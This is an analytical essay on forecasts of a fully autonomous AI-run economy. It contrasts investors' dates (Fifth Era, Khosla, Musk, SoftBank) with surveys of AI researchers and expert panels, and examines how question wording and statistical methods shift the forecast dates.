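# When a Fully Autonomous Digital Economy Might Arrive, and How Investors Should Treat the Uncertainty

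## What would count as a fully autonomous digital economy

In a fully autonomous digital economy, AI systems and machines, not people, would carry out most production, exchange and routine decisions. Software agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one, would buy, sell, schedule and keep the books. Robots would drive, dig and lift. People's main role would be to own these systems and set their goals. No country has such an economy today, and forecasts of its arrival run from a few years to the end of the century or later. The forecasts vary partly because forecasters disagree about technology, but a good deal of the variation arises because they are predicting different events.

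Fifth Era's *Coming Soon*, a letter from a venture investment firm that already invests in the idea, describes an economy in which machines and software become "the primary providers of goods and services" and people move from labor to "ownership, direction, and design". The firm expects this to happen first in software and later in physical work, perhaps not fully until the end of the century. The letter is less clear about how much human work may remain, since one passage describes human labor as the minor driver of the economy and another says people have stopped providing goods and services entirely. An economy in which people still do 40 percent of the work would meet the first definition. It would not meet the second if even one occupation still needed a person, and Fifth Era allows that care, hospitality and craft may survive as a premium niche. The workable threshold is therefore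 that machines and software do most of the work, although this makes the word "fully" a little too strong.

### Arthur's second economy

The idea is older than today's AI. In *The second economy* (2011), the economist W. Brian Arthur described what happens when a traveler puts a card into an airport kiosk. In the three or four seconds before the boarding pass comes out, computers check the flight, the seat, the traveler's history and the security records, and begin adjusting the aircraft's weight distribution. At Rotterdam, a portal that reads radio tags scans incoming freight and dispatches it, where people with clipboards used to check manifests and telephone ahead. Arthur called the sum of such processes a second economy, growing alongside the physical one. He considered it autonomous in the sense that people may design it but are not directly involved in running it.

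That is a good test because it allows human owners and designers but not human operators. However, it applies to processes, and a process can pass while the business around it still needs human workers, such as the person who, as Arthur noted, has to put the luggage on the belt.

Arthur also estimated the size of the second economy. He credited digitization with raising American productivity by about 2.4 percent a year and held the labor force constant, so output grew at the same rate and doubled in 30 years. Counting from 1995, the second economy would by 2025 be as large as the whole physical economy of 1995, or about half of the total. Arthur called this a very rough estimate. Even if it was right, machines had hardly caught up with people by 2025. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts American labor force participation, the share of adults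 who have a job or are looking for one, at 62 percent. The two figures are compatible because Arthur counted all the extra output that digital processes make possible, including whatever people produce with their help.

Six years later, Arthur (2017) shifted the emphasis in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, describing an "autonomous economy" whose main feature is that intelligence moves from workers' heads into algorithms that any business can use. Arthur's example was a Chinese phone app that recognizes a shopper's voice, looks up bank accounts and credit history, and makes a loan offer within seconds. If such systems steadily replace jobs, the hard problem shifts from how much the economy produces to how people get a share of the output once fewer of them earn wages.

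### Four events under one name

Forecasts of an autonomous economy often run together four events:

- AI becomes able to do all non-physical work, the kind people do at a screen or on the phone (digital feasibility).
- Machines become able to do all work, including wiring a house or lifting a patient (full feasibility).
- Machines actually do most of the work in firms and households (adoption).
- Most income goes to the owners of machines and other capital, and less than half to workers (the income shift).

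Feasibility here means that machines could do a job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Full feasibility implies digital feasibility, but little else about the order is fixed. Adoption can come before full feasibility, since machines could be doing most of the world's work while still being unable to do, say, a tenth of it. Adoption doesn't guarantee the income shift either, because the tasks left to people may pay very well if they are scarce and essential.

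An invented accounting practice with 20 staff shows how far apart the dates can fall. Digital feasibility comes in 2028, when a supplier offers an AI system that does all the staff's desk work better and at lower cost. The partners hand over bookkeeping in 2029 but keep tax returns with people until 2033, when their insurer agrees to cover the software's errors. Machines then do most of the firm's work, which marks adoption. Full feasibility comes in 2036, when an affordable robot can finally count stock at clients' premises. Machines can't legally sign audits until 2041. Clients also keep paying for a partner's name and judgment, so the income shift comes only in 2045, when pay for people stops being more than half of the firm's income. Four forecasters, each using a different one of these milestones, could correctly give four different dates for when accounting "became automated".

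A warehouse would automate on a different schedule, because software can be copied at almost no cost but someone has to build every robot. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a forecasting page about employment in that line of work, the forecaster Yann Riviere pointed out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots, regardless of what each one can do. Even if robots could do the work and every employer wanted to buy them, limited factory capacity would delay adoption.

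*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, similarly distinguishes three stages: a capability exists somewhere, firms deploy it widely, and it begins to affect productivity and labor markets. The study notes that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct.

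Economists seem to think this way when asked to separate the stages. Karger and colleagues described a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably. They told respondents that the scenario described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay real use. Under that scenario, the experts still forecast labor force participation of 55 percent in 2050.

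### Tasks, hours, decisions and income

Whether machines do most of the work depends on how work is measured. Before the accounting practice adopted its AI system, its staff completed 10,000 jobs a year in 30,000 hours. In 2035, software does 9,500 of those jobs, or 95 percent of tasks. Those are mostly small jobs that used to take 21,000 hours, or 70 percent of staff time. If 500 decisions a year commit the firm or a client to something, such as signing accounts or settling with the tax office, and software makes 100 of them alone, its share of decisions is 20 percent. Of the firm's $2 million in fees, $1.2 million pays people for their work, and the other $0.8 million, or 40 percent, goes to software suppliers and to the owners as profit. Machines therefore do most of the work when it is measured by tasks or hours, but not by decisions or income, and an observer who waits for either of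 the last two shares to pass one half will record a later date.

All four measures are imperfect. The share of tasks depends on how finely the work is divided. If every ledger entry counts as a task, machines have done most tasks for decades. The hours measure depends on the baseline. If cheap bookkeeping attracts new clients and staff spend their days advising them, machines may be doing 70 percent of the old work while human hours have not fallen. The share of decisions comes closest to Arthur's test of who is running things, but a single decision is hard to define and national statistics do not track the share. Income has the best data, since national accounts record the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. It also matters most directly to owners of capital.

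But income depends on prices, and Arthur used a thought experiment to show how badly prices can mislead. If autonomous processes provided everything people need at no cost, the economy would have no priced output, jobs or wages. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of the economy, is the total value of goods and services at their prices, so it would be zero even though automation was complete.

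The extreme case is unlikely, because the machines need electricity, chips and minerals. Fifth Era counts these among the scarce inputs worth investing in, and their owners can charge for them. The milder version of Arthur's point is more plausible: automated services can grow in use while shrinking as a share of spending. When free email replaces paid post, for example, measured output falls even though people send more messages.

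### The terms that forecasters use

Published forecasts rarely ask about an "autonomous economy". They ask about one of several technical targets, and the wording matters.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as achieved when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues contradict this wording by describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have read the question that way too.

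Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work, but each forecaster sets their own threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Under this definition, a system could cost four times as much as an accountant and still count as AGI, though most firms would have little reason to replace an accountant with it. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is a stricter standard that requires AI to match or exceed the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

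Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy's growth rate or the role of human labor as much as industrialization did. Because the term is defined by these effects, an economy could have transformative AI while most people still work.

### How to read a date

A serious timing forecast is a spread of probabilities over years. Here is an invented one, for adoption across the whole economy:

| By the end of | Chance that it has happened |
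|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2040 | 30% |
| 2060 | 50% |
| 2100 | 70% |
| Never | 30% |

This forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of happening by 2060, which makes 2060 her median, not the year in which she expects it. Her 10 percent year is 2030, the relevant date for anyone whom an early arrival would ruin. She has no 90 percent year and cannot give an average date, because she gives a 30 percent chance that the event never happens.

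If she is asked instead when it would happen, assuming it does, her median is the year by which her original chance reaches 35 percent, half of the 70 percent she gives to its happening at all. If the probability between 2040 and 2060 is spread evenly, that year is 2045. A headline writer could therefore truthfully report 2030, 2045 or 2060 without any change in her beliefs.

The median also doesn't show how wide the spread is. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance by 2055 and a 90 percent chance by 2070 could share her median of 2060 but would have far less reason to prepare this decade.

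The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question has this conditional form. The experts' median answers were an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel, and, if so, a median arrival year of 2050. If one person held both beliefs, their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and their unconditional median year would be around 2057.

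Grace and colleagues instead asked some respondents for the years by which they would give a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and others for the chance by fixed years. They then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The method can push a doubter's date out by centuries, but it cannot represent "never", because a gamma curve always rises to 100 percent eventually.

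Some forecasts also depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI system in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they call for such a slowdown in the same post. The 55 percent participation figure applies to a scenario that economists gave a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study by Karger and colleagues.

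### The range of dates

| Event | Source and target | Forecast | Only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital work, feasibility | Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | — |
| Digital work, feasibility | Forecasting Research Institute, AGI, spring 2026 | 25% by 2039; 50% by 2050; 75% by 2065 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80%) |
| All work, feasibility | Grace and colleagues, HLMI, 2023 | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
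| All work, feasibility | Grace and colleagues, FAOL, 2023 | 10% by 2037; 50% by 2116 | — |
| All work, adoption | Karger and colleagues, 2025–26 | 55% of adults still in the labor force in 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 (14%) |
| All work, adoption | Fifth Era, end state | Possibly about 2100 | — |

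## Why some investors expect it only late in the century

In Fifth Era's letter *Coming Soon*, London partner Mitchell Mechigian puts the full form of the autonomous economy as late as the end of the century. He thinks the software part has already begun, but expects regulation to stretch the rest of the transition over decades. He gives no date for the stage in between, when machines first do most of the work, so the end of the century is not his forecast for that stage.

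### The long trend

Mechigian sorts history into four eras according to who or what did the productive work. Hunter-gatherers used their own muscles, and farmers added the plow and domesticated animals. Merchants then grew rich through networks of people moving goods, and industrial workers operated machines. In each era people moved further from the physical task and closer to directing it. Fifth Era illustrates the trend with weapons. Someone who throws a rock does all the work, an archer relies on the bow for range, a drone pilot need not be present, and an autonomous weapon also makes the decision to attack. Mechigian traces this process back two million years, and the fifth era would extend it to every task.

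The trend is real, but it supports the thesis less than it seems to, because people still ran the economy in all four eras. Mechigian concedes that devices have mostly multiplied human labor and are only now starting to replace it. The venture investor Vinod Khosla doesn't rely on the trend at all. In *AI*, the summary of a 2024 essay, he argues that AI is different in kind because earlier technologies extended people's abilities without multiplying their minds.

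Mechigian makes a similar argument when answering the objection that every wave of automation has caused panic and then created new jobs. Earlier waves replaced muscle and routine thinking, so workers could move into jobs that needed judgment. AI is aimed at judgment itself, which may leave them no higher-level work to move into. That may well be right, but it is in tension with the claim that the autonomous economy is "evolution not revolution", because Mechigian needs one historical pattern to continue and another to break.

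Even if a trend were certain to continue, it would not establish when a fully autonomous digital economy will arrive. The hunter-gatherer era lasted for most of the past two million years, farming dominated for roughly ten thousand, and the industrial era is about 250 years old. An investor who expects eras to keep getting shorter could predict full autonomy well before 2100, while one who thinks the remaining human tasks are the hardest to hand over could expect it much later.

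### Whether competition removes the human

In Mechigian's account, competition drives the change. Once machines are faster and cheaper, firms that need a person to perform or approve some step lose to firms that don't. Mechigian asks readers to imagine a finance department in which someone must approve every cell of every spreadsheet. Even a single row entered by hand, he argues, would make the whole system slower and more prone to error.

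A sensible firm would have people check only some of its software's work, and the cost of those checks depends on how many it makes. Suppose an insurer uses software to settle 10,000 claims a year at $2 each, or $20,000 in total. Having a person check every claim at $30 would add $300,000, and a rival without checks could easily undercut it. Checking only the 200 largest claims would add $6,000. If those checks prevent one $10,000 mistake a year, the insurer spends $26,000, while its fully automated rival spends $30,000 including the mistake. Competition removes checkers who cost more than the mistakes they prevent. Better software will leave fewer checkers worth employing, but how quickly depends on error rates and the price of insurance against errors.

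If the law requires every insurer in a country to employ a licensed reviewer, none of them is at a disadvantage for having one. Mechigian replies that mandated inefficiency works like a tax, and that taxed systems eventually lose to untaxed ones. That is plausible where the untaxed rival can reach the customer, as when a foreign bookkeeping service undercuts a local one, but less so for emergency care, since someone who has just broken a hip needs a hospital nearby.

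Mechigian also predicts that the United States, China, the European Union, India and the Gulf states will each build their own chips, models and robots, because none will let a rival have the power to shut off its food or energy. This weakens the reply further, since foreign firms would then have fewer ways to compete with a regulated local industry. Governments might still loosen their rules for fear of falling behind, but the timing would depend on politics.

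In *The Commanding Heights*, an essay on who will profit from AI, Manidis and Roberts (2026) expect citizenship and licensing to protect workers in rich countries while many workers elsewhere lose their jobs. They also expect future firms to consist of a few operators directing models that do most of the work. Such firms would be largely autonomous even with people in charge. For example, a rule that a human must sign each audit protects the auditor who signs, but not the 20 people who used to prepare the file. Legal requirements can therefore delay a fully autonomous economy by decades while delaying the point at which machines do most of the work by much less.

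Customers can also keep people in work by paying more for care, hospitality and craft done by humans. Mechigian expects this premium niche to shrink as a share of the economy, as handmade chairs did in the furniture industry. But as automation makes goods cheaper, people may spend much of the savings on these services.

### Why software goes first

Mechigian gives four reasons why autonomy should arrive in software before it arrives in physical work:

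- A finished program can serve one user or a billion at almost the same cost.
- The fiber cables, cloud services and satellites that deliver it already exist.
- Law, accounting and administration have changed little in centuries, whereas mechanization has already taken the easy gains in physical labor.
- Software now writes software. Mechigian cites Google's chief executive for the figure that AI agents draft upwards of 75 percent of new code.

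This order is the most convincing part of the argument, and other investment writers use it too. *How AI will run the economy* (Zverev, 2026), for example, puts machines that see, hear and touch in the next stage of AI. The four reasons explain why software can spread quickly, but they don't explain why established firms would reorganize around it.

Amy Webb, a futurist who runs a consulting firm and speaks with more than 100 chief executives a year, sees little such reorganization. *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that one of her clients had run 14 or 15 AI pilots since the start of the year, none of which had scaled. Cheap code does not solve the problem Webb describes, which is that companies often run pilots without involving their legal and IT departments and then start from zero with the next one.

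In *20 Autonomous Digital Economy Leaders You Should Know* (2026), Fifth Era's partners write that they "just can't imagine" the work needed to convert a 500,000-person enterprise. They expect new companies to capture most of the value instead. If they are right, the speed of the transition depends on how fast new companies can win customers and licenses from existing ones.

The length of the gap between software and physical work is also unclear. Near the end of the letter, Mechigian writes that the physical part "will shortly follow", which is hard to reconcile with a transition that finishes at the end of the century. He bases the late date mainly on regulation, which he expects to make the transition last "decades rather than years", and on a comparison with retail, where physical shops have survived 40 years of online commerce. But "decades" could mean 2046 or 2096, and nothing in the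 argument favors either date. He also writes that the transition will "quite possibly" last until the end of the century, which could mean a 30 percent or an 80 percent chance that it will still be incomplete in 2090.

### Who buys the output if nobody earns wages

Mechigian calls this the hardest objection and does not claim to have solved it. He proposes that people own shares in the autonomous systems, or that governments distribute part of what the systems produce. He treats the problem as the central political consequence of the thesis rather than a refutation of it.

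He has a point about the accounting. If wages fall from $60 to $20 of every $100 of national income, the owners' share rises from $40 to $80, and total income is still $100. But former wage earners cut their spending, and owners may not spend enough to make up for it. If they don't, sales and total income fall, and firms have less reason to build new automated capacity.

Investors have taken this possibility seriously. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a hypothetical scenario set in 2028, with American unemployment at 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index down 38 percent from its peak. According to Fortune (2026), the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points on the Monday after the scenario circulated. A one-day fall in share prices is weak evidence that the scenario will happen.

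The distribution of income could also affect the date. Mechigian expects wealth to become more concentrated than at any time in modern history, and expects a correspondingly large political backlash. People who lose their wages will still be able to vote, and some business leaders might side with them. Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, would support regulation to slow AI-related layoffs. Voters would have less reason to resist if ownership of the machines became widespread early. Mechigian discusses backlash as a risk to investors' wealth, but it is equally a reason the transition might stall.

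### Dates from other investors

Khosla expects the change much sooner. In July 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that within five years AI would be able to do 80 percent of all jobs, and that by 2040 "the need to work will go away". In March 2026 he was still giving Fortune (2026) a date of about 2030. He is less consistent about what the 80 percent refers to. In the 2025 interview he spoke of AI doing both 80 percent of any job and 80 percent of all jobs. The first would leave every job needing a person for the remaining fifth, while the second would leave four-fifths of jobs needing nobody.

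Khosla's 2030 date is for when the technology becomes feasible, and he accepts that adoption may lag. In Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla’s AI Vision*, he said AI could outperform heart and brain surgeons in ten to fifteen years, "though regulation might hold that back". His forecast for 2030 and Mechigian's for the end of the century could therefore both be right. Their views conflict over 2040, because if nobody needs a wage by then, there is little room for another half-century of gradual transition.

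Elon Musk's dates are similar to Khosla's. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in "roughly five years". He called an age of abundance the most likely outcome and suggested checking in 2036, but said a world war could derail it. He also expects money to become meaningless within ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Khosla responded that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, 2026). The Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2026) advised readers not to take 2036 literally, because Musk often misses his dates and delivers later. Such a delay could still hurt investors whose returns depend on the date.

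Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has set a financial target instead. According to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026), he told shareholders in June 2026 that talk of a bubble was "blasphemy against AI" and that this was just the beginning. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *向ASI狂奔！孙正义：再干15年，目标1000万亿日元* (2026), reported that Son wants SoftBank's net assets to grow from ¥74 trillion to ¥1,000 trillion by 2042, driven by artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That requires growth of about 18 percent a year, below SoftBank's average of about 23 percent since 2010. The target implies that Son expects superintelligence to pay off within 16 years, but it doesn't establish how much work people will still be doing in 2042.

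MacroBusiness' *The future of AI* (2026) reported in November on a Deutsche Bank webinar in which Webb described AI as a general-purpose technology at the beginning of a shift that could play out over decades. She pointed out that excitement about AI ended in disappointment after the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and again after the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists), while the technology kept developing. This history is good reason to think that investors can lose money on a technology that eventually succeeds. It is weaker evidence about how long the current shift will take, because the programs of those earlier booms could do only a tiny part of the work that today's systems can.

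### What these statements can show

All five people stand to gain if others believe them. Fifth Era sells funds built on its thesis, and its newsletter about the 20 leading companies ends by inviting readers to discuss the firm's investment strategies. Khosla's firm was one of OpenAI's first institutional investors (Fortune, 2026). Musk's companies build AI models and humanoid robots, and The Economist remarked that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". SoftBank has put about $65 billion into OpenAI and related projects. Webb sells foresight services, which companies have more reason to buy if the transition is long and confusing.

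These interests can favor late dates as well as early ones. A founder raising money for robots benefits if buyers expect them soon, but a venture firm can benefit from describing a distant end state, because the opportunity looks enormous and clients cannot check the forecast before they commit their money.

Large investments suggest that the speakers are sincere, since Son would hardly put $65 billion into something he expected to fail. But such a bet can pay off even if the forecast behind it is wrong. If OpenAI's shares doubled by 2030 because other investors had come to expect superintelligence, SoftBank could sell at a profit. Mechigian writes that a thesis that resolves at the end of the century is not, on its own, a place to put money today, which is why his firm concentrates on software. Investors' choices show what they expect to rise in value over the period they plan to hold it,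 which may be only a few years.

None of the five attached a probability to these dates. Musk's "most likely outcome" could mean a 40 or a 90 percent chance. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once put the risk of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, he replied only that the risk was "not zero". Without probabilities, an investor can't tell how likely a speaker thinks a much earlier or later arrival is, and nobody can properly score the forecast afterwards. People can only wait for the dates to pass. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned in early 2026 that AI could fully automate most computer-based jobs within 18 months, or by about September 2027. Khosla's first date is 2030, and Musk's date for an age of abundance is 2036. Most of Fifth Era's current clients will not live to see whether Mechigian was right about the end of the century.

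## What surveys of researchers, economists and forecasters say

Unlike the investors, survey respondents give probabilities, and most have less money at stake. Three recent surveys are relevant to the autonomous economy: a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, a standing panel of experts and forecasters who answer new questions about AI each month, and a study of how economists and others think very capable AI would affect growth and employment. The researchers and the panel expect human-level AI around the middle of the century, although the researchers' date shifts by decades depending on how the question is worded. The economists expect most American adults to be in the labor force in 2050 even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030.

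### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Taken together, the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. They gave full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation, a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

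Both questions concern feasibility and neither excludes physical work, so the gap is hard to explain. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines could do everything a nurse does better and more cheaply than the nurse, they could presumably do nursing, and FAOL should arrive with HLMI or shortly afterwards. Yet the gap has appeared in every edition of the survey:

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
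|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The survey assigned questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to have arisen because more cautious people got the FAOL question. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it, but they suggest several explanations. One is that the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without disruption, while the FAOL question did not. That would explain a 69-year gap only if many respondents expected a disaster to hold up research for generations. Respondents may also have pictured "tasks" as desk work and "occupations" as including physical work, or they may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, despite being told not to.

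The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. FAOL arrives only when the last occupation becomes automatable, so someone who has just thought of a difficult one will tend to answer with it in mind. HLMI depends just as much on the hardest task, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt people to think of one.

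The jobs that AI researchers expected to be automated last also suggest that they were not thinking mainly of physical work. They tended to name jobs similar to their own, and the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics. The sciences had 77, healthcare practitioners 56 and management 49.

Nobody knows how many respondents read the FAOL question as being about adoption, so investors can't use 2116 as an adoption date. If most did, 2116 would be a forecast of something close to the autonomous economy itself. The 2047 date isn't for software alone, because HLMI includes physical work such as wiring houses and lifting patients.

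### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey's two ways of asking for a date also produced different answers, though both should reveal the same beliefs. A random half of respondents named years for given probabilities, while the other half gave probabilities for given years. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, and the second gave it the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. The widely quoted 2047 comes from weighting the two groups equally.

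*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the inconsistency in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Among respondents who named years, the median answer was a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30 percent. For FAOL, the median answer was a 50 percent chance within 70 years among respondents who named years, but only a 10 percent chance within 50 years among those who gave probabilities.

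Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate. An investor who plans around 2047 should therefore allow for an error of roughly ten years in either direction from this effect alone, before considering how well the researchers can forecast.

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are so similar that analysts should pool the answers. The pooled forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Pooling discourages people from quoting whichever date suits them. Of 20 publications Adamczewski checked that cited the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, none gave only the FAOL date and the other 13 gave neither. But 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and pooling them does not show which set is nearer the truth.

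The pooled forecast also uses the median respondent at each date, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities. Suppose seven out of ten researchers are certain that every occupation will be automatable by 2150 and three consider it practically impossible. The average chance stays near 70 percent for centuries, while the median is 100 percent by 2150. Adamczewski found this kind of split in opinion about FAOL, with one large cluster of answers for 2080 and 2100 near zero and another near certainty. As a result, the averaged forecast doesn't reach an 80 percent chance of FAOL until 2843. That year isn't a credible prediction, but Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better method.

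Researchers disagree more than they seem to realize. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 percent. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), only 10 percent answered "a lot" and 44 percent "not much".

### Forecasts of narrower tasks

The researchers also gave dates for 39 narrower tasks and expected most of them to be feasible within ten years. The exceptions included installing the wiring in a new house (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19 years) and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years). The most distant task was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which they expected to be feasible in 27 years, in 2050.

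Experts surveyed in 2025 expected progress in mathematics sooner, but they were forecasting an easier event. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presents the expert panel's first results, reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30 percent or less. The same panel's forecast for programming already looks too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a later round, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of the problems from one calendar quarter.

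In 2016, experts also seem to have been too optimistic about many tasks. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had a later date in 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, dates for individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and FAOL by 48. Near dates naturally shift by fewer years than distant ones, but the researchers still seem to have revised their general outlook much more than their view of the particular things AI would have to learn.

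Many respondents named computing and mathematical jobs as among the last to become automatable. If the 2116 FAOL date depends on that guess, the programming result suggests the date may be too late. But progress in programming is a poor guide to when AI will be able to wire a house, which the researchers expected in 2040, because wiring takes physical work as well as reasoning.

By May 2026, the latest published answers from AI Impacts' survey of researchers were about two and a half years old. *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods (Grace, 2025), mentions a 2024 edition with results "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by then. Those results could show how much researchers' views have changed.

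### The expert panel's date for AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more current survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. It is planned to run for three years, with a new round, or wave, of questions each month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts then included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in past tournaments.

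In Wave 8 of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's definition of AGI, described earlier, covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person.

The experts' dates assume that this happens, so the overall chance for each year is 0.8 times the figure they gave:

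| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The probability therefore reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is approximate because it combines the median answers to separate questions as if one person had given them all. The first row may matter most to investors, because a one-in-five chance that AI can do nearly all desk work within 13 years is too large to ignore in any investment meant to last that long.

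Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a slightly earlier median of 2047, which implies a little over 40 percent by 2050. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI about a 21 percent chance by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. The questions differ, because in the tournament the philosopher Nick Bostrom would judge whether AGI existed, but the estimated chance of arrival by mid-century has roughly doubled while the estimate for the whole century has hardly changed.

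The panel's date is surprisingly late compared with the one from the researchers' survey. In 2023, AI researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, while the panel's 50 percent date for AGI is about a decade later. Yet HLMI is much harder to achieve than the panel's AGI, because it requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The panel also answered two and a half years after the researchers, following rapid progress. The panel's mix of economists, policy specialists and AI researchers may partly explain the later date, but *Introducing LEAP* found few differences between the professions. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, only 32, or 7.8 percent, showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than the 5 percent expected by chance.

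In Wave 8, the institute also asked experts how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 24 percent chance to an impact like that of agriculture and 11 percent to an even greater one, comparable to the rise of humans. The combined 35 percent is well above the 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 35 percent is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the AGI figure comes from medians. Some experts may also expect AI to transform society before it meets the definition of AGI.

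The institute had also asked the scale question nine months earlier, so the answers show which way opinion is moving. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. These revisions are modest given that, over the same period, an AI system reached the programming score that the panel's median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

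### Predicting what a panel will say

Forecasts on the AGI question predict whether a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, not whether it will actually exist. The institute uses this approach so that it can score forecasts later, even if people dispute what happened. Critics have shown that it can also produce misleading numbers.

LEAP's first wave included a question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But the pseudonymous blogger titotal, following up a complaint by Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. An expert who believes that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens should answer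 23 percent, even if they see no chance of rapid progress themselves.

Asking instead for the chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" would not have solved the problem. In titotal's example, a respondent gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. They think the panel has a 90 percent chance of calling progress rapid if it is, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Their honest answer about the panel would then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent, which is more than one and a half times the chance they give to rapid progress itself.

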